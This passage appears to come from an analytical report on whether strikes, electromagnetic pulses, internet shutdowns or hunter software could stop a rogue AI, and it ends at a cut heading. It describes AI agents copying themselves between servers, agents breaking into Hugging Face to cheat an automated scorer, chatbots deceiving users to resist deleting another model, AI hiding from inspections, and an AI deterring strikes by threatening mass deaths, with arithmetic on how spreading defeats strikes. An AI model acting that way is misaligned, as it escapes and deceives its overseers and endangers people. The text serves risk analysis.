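Other researchers dispute how much soot would rise that high. At Los Alamos, Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires from a similar war between India and Pakistan for *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). They found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it, and that significant global cooling was highly unlikely. Critics, including Robock, replied that the simulation had assumed too little fuel for the fires. The dispute is about burning cities. Strikes on a few data centers in a desert would produce little soot by either side's estimate, but a hundred strikes on data centers in and around cities might come much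 closer to the India–Pakistan scenario, even before any other country responded.

A HEMP attack would avoid most of this. It would cause no blast or fallout on the ground and probably start few fires. It would harm people by cutting off their electricity, and the number of victims would depend mostly on how long the power stayed off. Savage and colleagues dismiss the idea that a pulse would return the country to the Stone Age, and doubt that more than a very small fraction of vehicles would stop. But they note that the rest would soon need gasoline, which might be hard to supply without the grid. The blackouts in Ukraine suggest how people would suffer, though repair crews there could get spare parts from abroad. After dozens of explosions over several continents, there might be nobody able to send help.

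### Would people lose more than the AI?

Vermeer says a HEMP attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to keep fighting it. The best argument that it would is that people can live without electronics, as they did for most of history, and an AI cannot. If a pulse could destroy every computer on Earth, it would end the AI and leave a much smaller and poorer humanity alive. Someone who expected the AI to kill everyone might accept that outcome.

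But an electromagnetic pulse would leave many computers working, and an AI needs very few to keep running. Suppose 10,000 copies were running separately, each with the same independent chance *p* of surviving. The chance that none survived would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For this to reach even one half, *p* could be no more than about 0.00007, or one in 14,000. An attack that destroyed 99 percent of the copies would leave about a hundred. In reality, copies in the same building would often survive or fail together, but a government could hardly count on every building failing.

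A power grid is much easier to bring down than an AI with many copies, because the grid's parts depend on one another. Failures in a small part can spread until a whole region loses power, as happened in the 2003 blackout. Damage that left most of the AI's copies intact could therefore deprive people of electricity, telephones and clean water.

The copies would need electricity too. If the blackout lasted and nobody could refuel the generators, most copies would stop within days or weeks. People would probably outlast them, though many would die. But some data centers have their own gas plants, and a small copy could run on solar power. Two servers that draw 20 kilowatts around the clock would need roughly 100 kilowatts of panels, about 500 square meters, and batteries for the night. A large shop's roof could hold the panels, although the pulse might damage the electronics that connect them.

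The attack would also make the remaining copies of the AI harder to find and disconnect. Investigators would need working networks to trace the AI's activity, and engineers would need them to coordinate with utilities to disconnect it. Savage and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the US military had long protected important systems against the pulse, but that the civilian sector had done little to protect its own. Soldiers might keep some of their communications, while the power companies and data center operators who knew how to cut the AI's power would lose theirs.

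Better protection of the public grid would reduce the harm to people and would also be useful against solar storms. EPRI has begun testing protective equipment at more than a dozen substations. But the more of the grid that survived a pulse, the more electricity would still reach the AI. Stocks of food, spare transformers and independent radios would help people much more than they would help the AI.

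Vermeer suggests keeping HEMP as an absolute last resort, especially against an AI with a strong physical presence, for instance through robots. But he argues that an attack would be extremely counterproductive if people lost their computers, communications and power while the AI kept operating through shielded robots or restored itself from backups. An AI advanced enough to maintain its own machines would have a strong reason to shield them. A pulse would be more likely to work against an AI that still depended on ordinary unshielded computers and human maintenance, but people would also have other ways to stop that kind of AI, such as withholding fuel and repairs.

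## Could it spread beyond the reach of strikes?

A rogue AI that had copied its weights to machines around the world would be very hard to wipe out. Crippling it would be easier, because running it takes chips, which are much scarcer than the disk space needed to store it. When people disagree about whether force could work, often some mean destroying every copy and others mean leaving the AI too little compute to be dangerous.

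### What has to survive

A stored copy of the weights could stay in a drawer or a rented storage account for years, and no air force could bomb every place it might be. But the copy does nothing until somebody loads it onto enough chips. If a government destroyed every running copy, finding the stored ones would be much less urgent and would fall to police and intelligence agencies.

How much harm a running copy could do depends on the model's capabilities and what it is connected to. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a 2025 paper which argued that being able to copy itself does not make an AI dangerous, and that its autonomy, objectives, persistence and access to tools matter far more. On this view, a handful of surviving copies might be only a nuisance, unless one of them could, for example, design a biological weapon.

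### The arithmetic of a strike on many sites

Suppose a rogue AI is running at 50 sites, and the attackers have a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that they destroy all 50 is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077,

or about 8 percent. On average 2.5 sites survive. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 50, the attackers would need to destroy each site with a probability of 99.9 percent.

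The same strike looks much better if the AI needs several sites to remain dangerous:

| Sites the AI needs to remain dangerous | Chance that the strike leaves it with too few |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% |

So a strike that would almost certainly fail to eradicate the AI would almost certainly destroy most of its compute.

The attackers could strike again. If the AI set up no new sites in the meantime and the second round was as effective as the first, each site would have a 0.25 percent chance of surviving both, and the chance of destroying all 50 would rise to 0.9975⁵⁰, or 88 percent. But if each site could set up another every hour, an average of 2.5 survivors would grow back to 50 in less than five hours. The value of a second round therefore depends largely on whether people can stop the AI from spreading between attacks.

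These calculations assume that strikes on different sites succeed or fail independently, which is unrealistic. Bombs rarely miss a known, undefended building, so the 5 percent chance of failure would come mostly from sites the attackers had not found, and they would probably look for all the sites in the same way. Suppose they have one detection method, with a 95 percent chance of finding every site and a 5 percent chance of finding none. Then the chance of destroying all 50 sites is 95 percent rather than 8 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that the AI loses nothing. A second round of strikes would not help, because the same method would miss the same sites.

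A real search method would probably find some kinds of site more reliably than others. Looking for heavy power use, for example, might find all the large sites but few of the small ones. The attackers might not know which sites they had missed. If they saw no sign of the AI after a strike, they might have destroyed it, or it might still be running somewhere they had never looked.

### Rogue replication

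In November 2024 the nonprofit METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication. According to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, METR identified agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown on their own as a distinct kind of threat. Vermeer cites the same analysis for the scenario behind his RAND study, in which copies of an AI coordinate over the internet. Unlike an ordinary malfunction, such a system cannot be stopped in a single place.

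To spread this way, an AI would have to get its weights out of its developer's control, pay for chips or break into someone's servers, install itself there, and keep running without the owner shutting it down. Its copies would have to be able to do the same.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models on simplified versions of these steps, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 such tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

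AISI concluded that the models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60 percent chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* notes that AISI also had no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But these results are more than a year old, and by then the scores had risen twelvefold in about two years.

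### An AI that copied itself from server to server

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research in Berkeley, published an experiment in which they told an AI agent to break into a server on an isolated network, install a working copy of a model there and check that the copy responded. They left one simple security flaw in each target server.

One open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 33 percent of the attempts in which it did not refuse the task. A larger one succeeded in 19 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent, compared with 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. But The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out that closed models such as Claude have no access to their own weights, so they installed an open model on somebody else's server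 instead of copying themselves.

The researchers also started one small open model on a machine in Canada and gave it a single instruction. It copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports two opposite reactions. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and one of the researchers, said the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

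O'Reilly's objection is strong when applied to the experiment itself. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their servers lacked the defenses of real ones, that they told the agents which server to attack, and that every server had suitable chips. They did not test whether agents could find such servers, which they think would probably be the hardest step outside the laboratory. They also tested whether a model could replicate when told to, not whether it would try on its own.

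Their success rates also allow a rough estimate of how many servers each copy would have to attack for the AI to keep spreading. The number of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one other before somebody shuts it down. At a success rate of 19 percent, a copy would need to attack more than five suitable servers on average, while at 81 percent two would be enough. The owners of the world's servers could therefore stop the growth without blocking every attempt, as long as they shut copies down faster than new ones appeared.

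### What happened at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 faced a real company's defenses, not a laboratory's. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's investigation and the outside analysis it requested from METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had set the agents cybersecurity problems, some of which may have been impossible to solve. Their main aim in the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating.

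Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had peaked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed warning signs weeks earlier and that the agents had also gained access to other companies' systems.

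The incident weakens the claim that AI agents can only break into poorly defended systems. It also shows how long an AI might have to spread before anyone notices. Air and colleagues found that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent that went unnoticed for a week could in principle make many copies if it found enough chips.

But it was not rogue replication. Forlini describes no attempt by the agents to copy their model's weights, and they did not need to pay for anything because OpenAI had given them an unusually large amount of compute.

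Investigators also needed time to work out what the agents had done. OpenAI (2026) brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the agents' activity in its own network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere. It published its full findings on 26 August, five weeks after identifying the agents responsible. A government planning a strike would need to list the affected sites much sooner, while the AI was still active.

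### Why spreading would be difficult

An AI could copy its weights cheaply, but running the copies would be expensive. Air and colleagues put the price of renting two H100 chips at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, the 16 chips that hold a trillion-weight model would cost $40 to $64 an hour, or roughly $350,000 to $560,000 a year. A thousand copies would cost $350 million to $560 million a year, and 30,000 copies, the number a one-gigawatt site could run, would cost more than $10 billion a year. An AI might earn or steal some of this money, but it would be hard to spend billions on chips without being noticed by the few companies that rent them out on that scale.

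Even if the AI could pay for computing power, its copies would run on other companies' machines, and a cloud company can close an account in minutes. An AI that had spread through commercial data centers would depend on hundreds of owners not discovering it, and once they did, most would have no reason to protect it.

An AI could avoid paying for compute by stealing it, but few servers that can be reached from the internet have suitable chips. Advanced chips are expensive enough that their owners usually have plans for them, so if an AI took over 16 of them, whoever had been using them would probably notice that their work had stopped. An AI installing itself would also cause large file transfers and unusual chip activity. Air and colleagues caution that such activity is routine at companies that work with AI, and cite a finding that companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder.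 Still, owners already alarmed by a known rogue AI would presumably look harder.

The AI could not easily get around the shortage by combining scattered chips. If it split a model across 16 machines in different cities, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between one machine and the next, each word would have to pass through all 16 in turn. That would take 16 × 50 = 800 milliseconds, so the model would produce little more than one word a second on each task. It could work on many tasks at once, but losing one machine would interrupt them all. Training a successor this way would be much harder still.

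Smaller models avoid most of these difficulties. The open model that copied itself across three continents runs on one chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and Air and colleagues say it would fit on a high-end consumer graphics card. It is also far less capable than the leading models, so the systems that spread most easily at any given time are probably the least dangerous. But small models are improving quickly, and a rogue AI might be able to train one to imitate it.

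### Open models a few months behind

Open-weight models are already dispersed, since anyone can keep a copy. AISI cited estimates that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a government that destroyed every copy of a dangerous closed model might have only that long before anyone could download something about as capable.

This would not necessarily put the world back in the same danger, because the open model might have no tendency to go rogue. But people can cheaply remove the safety training from an open model, and somebody could deliberately set one up to replicate. Strikes would be hopeless against it, because the attackers could not tell its copies from the thousands of legitimate ones.

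The gap may also grow. AISI says its future is uncertain and depends partly on whether the developers of open models can get enough compute and keep publishing their weights. A government frightened enough to bomb a data center would presumably also try to stop those developers from publishing. It would need other governments to do the same, as it would for most measures that would make force useful for more than a few months.

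### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet might stop an AI from spreading through it. Vermeer considers three ways the United States could attempt this at short notice and finds serious problems with all of them.

One option is to make the large carriers that connect the world's networks stop routing traffic. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, although many are based abroad. It would also have to assume that the AI could not find other routes through smaller networks. Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI might easily find them.

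Another option is to shut down the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. This looks more practical, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers are based in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. But other computers keep copies of the directory's entries, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem", and its loss might hurt people more than the AI.

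The most thorough method is to disconnect the equipment, which includes more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, satellites, and private lines. Vermeer thinks nobody could disconnect all of it in time. Disabling the busiest exchange points and cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through.

Even a partial shutdown might help more than he suggests. A terabyte of weights, which a fast link can carry in 80 seconds, would take more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. Damage to the internet could therefore stop an AI from quickly setting up new copies of a large model. It would do much less to stop existing copies from coordinating, because short messages need very little bandwidth.

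A complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI, because every copy could keep running where it was and controlling any equipment on the same local network. If the internet came back before people found every copy, the AI could start spreading again. Vermeer stresses that people would have to eradicate it by some other means and coordinate that work without the internet.

A long internet shutdown could also severely harm those who imposed it, because banks, emergency services, industrial control systems and some military functions depend on the internet. A short shutdown timed to coincide with strikes might be more useful. It could slow the AI's attempts to replace the sites it had lost, which would make a second round of strikes worthwhile, but it would not help the attackers find sites they had missed.

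### Using AI to hunt AI

Vermeer also considers fighting a rogue AI with other software. He describes two kinds, neither of which exists yet.

"Digital vermin", an idea credited to Edward Geist of RAND, would be programs that copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and waste processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would need to break into the systems the AI was using and change themselves quickly enough to survive its countermeasures. Ideally they would include an off switch for use after the crisis, but the AI might find and use it.

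"Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need to be good enough at hacking to reach the copies, capable enough to defeat an opponent that adapts, and still under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible, since restrictions that keep the AI under control could also make it too weak to win.

Obedience is already a problem with ordinary chatbots. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. A hunter's developers would have to train out that behavior and trust that they had succeeded, perhaps with little time for testing.

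The hunter might have much more compute, however. The rogue AI would have to find chips and get past their owners' defenses, while governments and companies could give the hunter whole data centers. If capability depends mainly on compute, this might make up for the restrictions. Vermeer considers software of this kind more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but still highly speculative.

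Bombing would hinder the hunter, because the hunter would need the same data centers an attacker might want to destroy. A HEMP attack could also cut off its power. Shutting down the internet would keep the hunter from reaching the copies it was supposed to delete, so Vermeer suggests sending in the hunter before shutting down the internet. But the rogue AI could keep spreading while the hunter worked, so a government that chose this order would be betting that the hunter could delete copies faster than the AI could make them.

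## Would the danger be seen and the order carried out?

Before anyone can bomb a rogue AI, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, work out that an AI is responsible, decide to attack, get the order to the armed forces and have them carry it out. If each step had a 90 percent chance of succeeding in time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 0.9⁵ = 59 percent of the time. A capable AI could make the odds worse by interfering with several steps at once. But some steps, such as getting the order through, would be much harder to interfere with than others, because armed forces have spent decades preparing to give orders in the middle of an attack.

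### Noticing the problem

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes how the United States watches for missiles. Satellites detect the heat of a launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile. Satellites cannot detect an AI copying itself from one server to another.

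Most of the evidence would belong to private companies. Participants in RAND's exercise on rogue AI pointed out that the US government has little ability of its own to monitor an AI's behavior and would need information from whoever owned or operated the affected networks. OpenAI had its agents' records, but it didn't find that they were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack had peaked. A government that had to request records from several companies might well take longer.

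The AI might also hide. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns that a capable system could recognize tests and learn which kinds of behavior make people intervene and which failures they are likely to miss. Developers who reward a system for passing inspections may inadvertently train it to control what its inspectors see. The owners of stolen chips would probably still notice the theft before long, but perhaps only after the AI had spread.

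### RAND's rehearsals

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is the most detailed published rehearsal of what would happen next. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, participants played the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

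| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

About a third of the participants had worked in government, some as deputy secretaries. The researchers invited people from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. But nine of the 12 people in the third run were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth was a current or former official.

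The scenario had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack had hit computer-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was behind it. The second turn was set a week later. By then investigators had confirmed that AI agents were acting on their own, had spread through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

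### Who did it?

In the first turn, what the participants wanted to do depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent further Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help almost immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

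A government could hardly prepare for war with China while asking it for help. Smith and colleagues withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so much of the discussion was bound to be about who was attacking. But these responses would conflict however the scenario was written.

A rogue AI would be hard to tell from one following a government's orders, because both might run on the same servers and break into the same systems. The participants wanted a way to find out quickly where an agent had come from, who owned it and whether an attack was deliberate. Several pointed out that most of the people who could do this are employed by AI companies. If the agent came from a Chinese company, investigators would need that company's help, which they would be unlikely to get after accusing China of starting a war.

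Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defenses of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But when they could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned toward more aggressive and dangerous responses.

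In the second turn, all the participants knew that the attacker was a rogue AI, but many said that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so widely. They still wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They had no rules of engagement for such an enemy and no detailed plan for finding and shutting down the systems it had taken over.

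This was the judgment of 50 people reacting to a story, and the exercise did not test whether any weapon would work. The researchers had also chosen to emphasize loss of control, and by the second turn the agents had already had a week to spread. The finding is therefore mostly a warning about recognizing a rogue AI too late. Participants might have been more hopeful if they had recognized it on the first day.

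### Deciding on information from machines

Leaders would have to decide based on what their staff told them, and their staff increasingly rely on AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* He added that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot. But a person who has a few seconds to approve a recommendation may not be able to check it.

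People tend to defer to a machine they think is more capable or objective than they are, even when it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. The Federation of American Scientists notes that it is especially strong when people are short of time or overloaded with information, as they would be in this kind of emergency. People can also ignore a tool because it has been wrong before, so an official who had seen several false warnings about AI agents might dismiss a correct one. People who rely on such tools for years may also lose the skills to check them.

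The federation says an AI with broad access is like an insider, who is dangerous because they already have passwords and know how the organization works. If such an AI went rogue, it could alter the data that officials see, or take advantage of staff who approve whatever the system recommends. The problem would be worse if the rogue AI were a copy of a model that the armed forces were using. Analysts would then have to stop trusting their own tools, or check everything by hand, when they had the least time to do it.

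The AI might delay a strike just by creating doubt about who was responsible or which sites to hit, without convincing a president of an elaborate lie. RAND's participants disagreed even though nobody was deceiving them. Some wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others thought this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

An AI adviser could also mislead leaders without going rogue. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that in research at King's College London, advanced AI models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 percent of simulated crises. Simulations may be a poor guide to the advice a model would give in a real nuclear crisis, but there is little better evidence because few if any governments have used AI to help make decisions in one. Asking a model which data centers to bomb would be unwise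 unless people also worked out the answer separately.

Leaders can partly protect themselves from deception by getting reports from people who have visited a site, asking allies what they see and meeting their advisers in person. An AI that controlled every screen in the Pentagon could not change what an engineer reported after walking through a data center. These methods are slow, but a president deciding whether to bomb a few sites would probably have time for some of them.

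### Getting the order through

Command and control means the people, procedures and communications through which leaders learn of a threat and give orders to armed forces. The most elaborate such system in the United States is for nuclear weapons, and it has more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, telephone lines and radios. Cortino and Murphy explain that the armed forces must always be able to carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons and must never use them without one, and that these two requirements are in tension.

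Engineers built this system piece by piece from the 1950s on, and its equipment and facilities last had a major upgrade in the 1980s. The Pentagon is now replacing large parts of it, in some cases with networks and digital services that work more like the internet. Cortino and Murphy warn that some of these may be untested in wartime conditions, and that AI could disrupt orders or sensor data, causing confusion and slowing the response.

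US government auditors take the danger of cyberattack seriously. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced the *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026), which is to examine how well the Pentagon is reducing the risks to its high-risk nuclear command systems. An older audit by the Government Accountability Office found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, had fully met only four of six basic cybersecurity requirements in its ordinary computer systems, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*. Those systems, which include computers for designing weapons, do not transmit launch orders.

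None of this shows that a rogue AI could take over or block the nuclear command system. The age of some equipment also helps protect it. Officials told GAO that today's warheads are so old that they generally contain little at-risk information technology, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*. Newer warheads, due to enter the stockpile after 2030, may contain more.

The system also has many ways of sending the same order. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) describes aircraft that can take over if an attack destroys ground command centers, and radio signals that reach submerged submarines. If a president had four independent channels and an attacker had an even chance of blocking each one, all four would fail about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). The real figure could be higher because channels may share equipment and the network depends partly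 on commercial infrastructure. Even so, an AI would have to defeat several different technologies at once to stop the order.

People check the orders too. Two authorized operators have to confirm and act on an order, and no one person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Crews compare the message with sealed codes they received in advance. Most American nuclear weapons also have electronic locks that open only with the right code.

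These checks are much better at preventing an unauthorized launch than at ensuring an authorized one. A crew that cannot verify an order does not launch. That is the safest rule against forged messages, but it also means that confusion tends to help whoever wants to prevent a strike. A rogue AI would probably find it far easier to delay a nuclear attack than to start one.

### Carrying out an ordinary airstrike

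Governments would be far more likely to use conventional weapons than nuclear ones against a data center, but conventional forces have less of this protection and are adopting AI faster. The Pentagon is building a network to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all its services, with AI to combine the data. The armed forces also depend on commercial cloud companies and satellite operators. The Federation of American Scientists points out that in a crisis it may be unclear whether military or civilian customers would get priority for scarce computing power.

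The larger the strike, the more it would depend on networks the AI might be able to disrupt. A president could order an attack on one data center in person, and a few crews could carry it out with little more than a map. A strike on 50 sites in several countries within the same hour would need accurate target lists, aerial refueling, permission from other governments and constant communication. Spreading to more sites would therefore protect an AI both by giving the attackers more to hit and by making them more dependent on those networks.

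Participants in one of RAND's runs expected the agents to have compromised much of the world's telecommunications by the second turn. They concluded that the government would need a trusted way to communicate outside the normal networks. Companies and foreign governments would also need access to it, because they would own many of the machines. The nuclear command system connects a president with military crews, so it would be little help in reaching a cloud company in Singapore.

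Crews might also hesitate. They train to attack foreign enemies, so if ordered to bomb a data center in their own country or an ally's, they might suspect a forgery or doubt that the order was lawful. Governments could reduce the delay by rehearsing such orders.

### Keeping people in control

Governments have discussed human control mainly in connection with nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), that calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved the draft by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists France, Israel,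 North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained.

A government can vote against the resolution without wanting machines to launch its missiles. The American delegation had objected to a related resolution on military AI because it feared the start of centralized global control over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that no nuclear power has authorized an AI to launch. It also reports that Russia, China and the United States discussed an agreement on human control around the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. But no binding law requires human control. The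 Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind.

Such commitments would make it harder for a rogue AI to gain control of nuclear weapons. They would also rule out an automatic nuclear response to a rogue AI, which a government might otherwise want if it feared its leaders would decide too slowly. But they could not ensure that the person in control had accurate information.

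### False alarms

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, refused to report the alert as a confirmed attack because he thought a real American first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Petrov told the BBC 30 years later that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night" and that nobody would have contradicted him if he had passed the report on.

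Petrov could recognize the false alarm because he knew roughly what a real attack would look like. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a rogue AI. A warning of an intercontinental missile is also settled within about half an hour, when the missile either arrives or doesn't, but an alarm about an AI might never be settled, because an AI that has gone quiet may be hiding.

At the rate that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted in the summer of 2026, people report about 4,100 loss-of-control incidents a year. Suppose a screening process wrongly flagged 1 percent of them as emergencies that might need a military response. That would produce 41 false alarms a year, and probably no real emergencies. If a second, independent check were wrong equally often, about one false alarm would pass both checks every two and a half years. Two AI monitors with similar training might make the same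 mistake, so the second check would be more useful if a person did it by inspecting the machines.

Someone might also cause a false alarm deliberately. A government could try to make a rival's data center look like the source of an attack, and a rogue AI could direct suspicion toward a site it was not using. Cortino and Murphy warn that cyberattacks on parts of a country's nuclear command system could look like the start of an attack on its forces, and that the country might blame the wrong attacker. If the United States were tricked into bombing a Chinese data center, it would leave the AI running and make an enemy of the country whose help it needed most.

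More checking reduces the danger of a mistaken strike but gives a real rogue AI more time to spread. The best way to ease this conflict is to start with steps that a government can undo. Cutting off a suspect data center for a day would cost its customers money, but the operator could reconnect it if the suspicion proved false. The government could use that day to send in inspectors and ask other governments whether they recognized the agents. RAND's participants wanted a private channel to China set up beforehand for this kind of emergency. The channel would need to work even if the internet was down.

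## Could it deter an attack by threatening people?

A rogue AI that expected an attack might threaten to kill large numbers of people if the attack came. The threat could well deter a government that thought the AI might turn out to be harmless, or that doubted a strike would work. It would be much less likely to deter a government that expected the AI to kill everyone anyway.

### What makes a threat work

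Deterring someone means keeping them from acting by threatening to harm them if they do. A threat works if the target believes it, if the harm would outweigh what the target stands to gain, and if holding back would avoid the harm. For example, a robber who is going to shoot everyone regardless gives nobody a reason to hand over their money.

Nuclear deterrence works in some disputes and fails in others. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, attribute its success in the Cold War to each superpower's ability to destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, known as a second strike. But American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Too little was at stake for Americans to risk a Russian counterstrike, so a nuclear threat would not have been credible.

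An AI facing destruction would have everything at stake, but it could retaliate only if some copies survived or if its destruction automatically triggered the harm. Goldstein and Salib describe "dead hand" systems, which would launch a country's nuclear weapons unless somebody kept canceling the launch. They consider such measures extraordinarily dangerous because of the increased risk of an accidental launch.

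The AI might also have to prove that it could carry out its threat, and doing so could weaken its position. If it blacked out a city to show that it controlled the grid, engineers would learn where to look for the fault.

### When would a strike still be worth it?

A simple calculation shows how these conditions fit together. Its numbers are invented for illustration and come from no published study. Let

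- *s* be the chance that a strike destroys the AI,
- *p* the chance that the AI causes a catastrophe if nobody stops it,
- *L* the number of lives lost in that catastrophe,
- *q* the chance that the AI carries out its threat if the government strikes, and
- *H* the number of lives lost if it does.

Without a strike, the expected loss is *pL*. After a strike, the catastrophe can still happen if the strike failed, which adds (1 − *s*)*pL*, and the threat adds *qH*. Striking is better when

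*pL* > (1 − *s*)*pL* + *qH*, which simplifies to *spL* > *qH*.

Suppose *p* is 0.3, *L* is 8 billion, *q* is 0.5 and *H* is 1 billion. Then *pL* is 2.4 billion and *qH* is 0.5 billion, so *s* must exceed 0.5 / 2.4, or about 0.21. On these numbers, a 50% chance of losing a billion people would not deter a government whose strike had a 25% chance of working.

Spreading across more sites strengthens the AI's threat by lowering *s*. If the attackers have an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each site and must destroy them all, a strike is barely worthwhile against 30 sites (*s* = 0.215) but not against 31 (*s* = 0.204). Spreading out probably also raises *q*, because surviving copies could retaliate.

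The result also depends heavily on how dangerous the government thinks the AI is. With *q* and *H* unchanged:

| Chance of catastrophe without a strike | Chance of success that makes a strike worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | None, even if success is certain |
| 10% | More than 63% |
| 30% | More than 21% |
| 95% | More than 7% |

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would attack even if success were unlikely, while a skeptic of AI risk would not attack at all. Two governments with the same intelligence and bombers could therefore respond to the same threat in opposite ways.

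An AI that made such a threat would also give people a reason to think it was dangerous. A government that had put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent would almost certainly raise its estimate after the AI threatened to kill a billion people. If the estimate rose to 95 percent, a strike that had not made sense before would be worthwhile even if it was fairly unlikely to succeed. Threatening people might therefore be a mistake unless the AI had already lost their trust.

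### What the calculation leaves out

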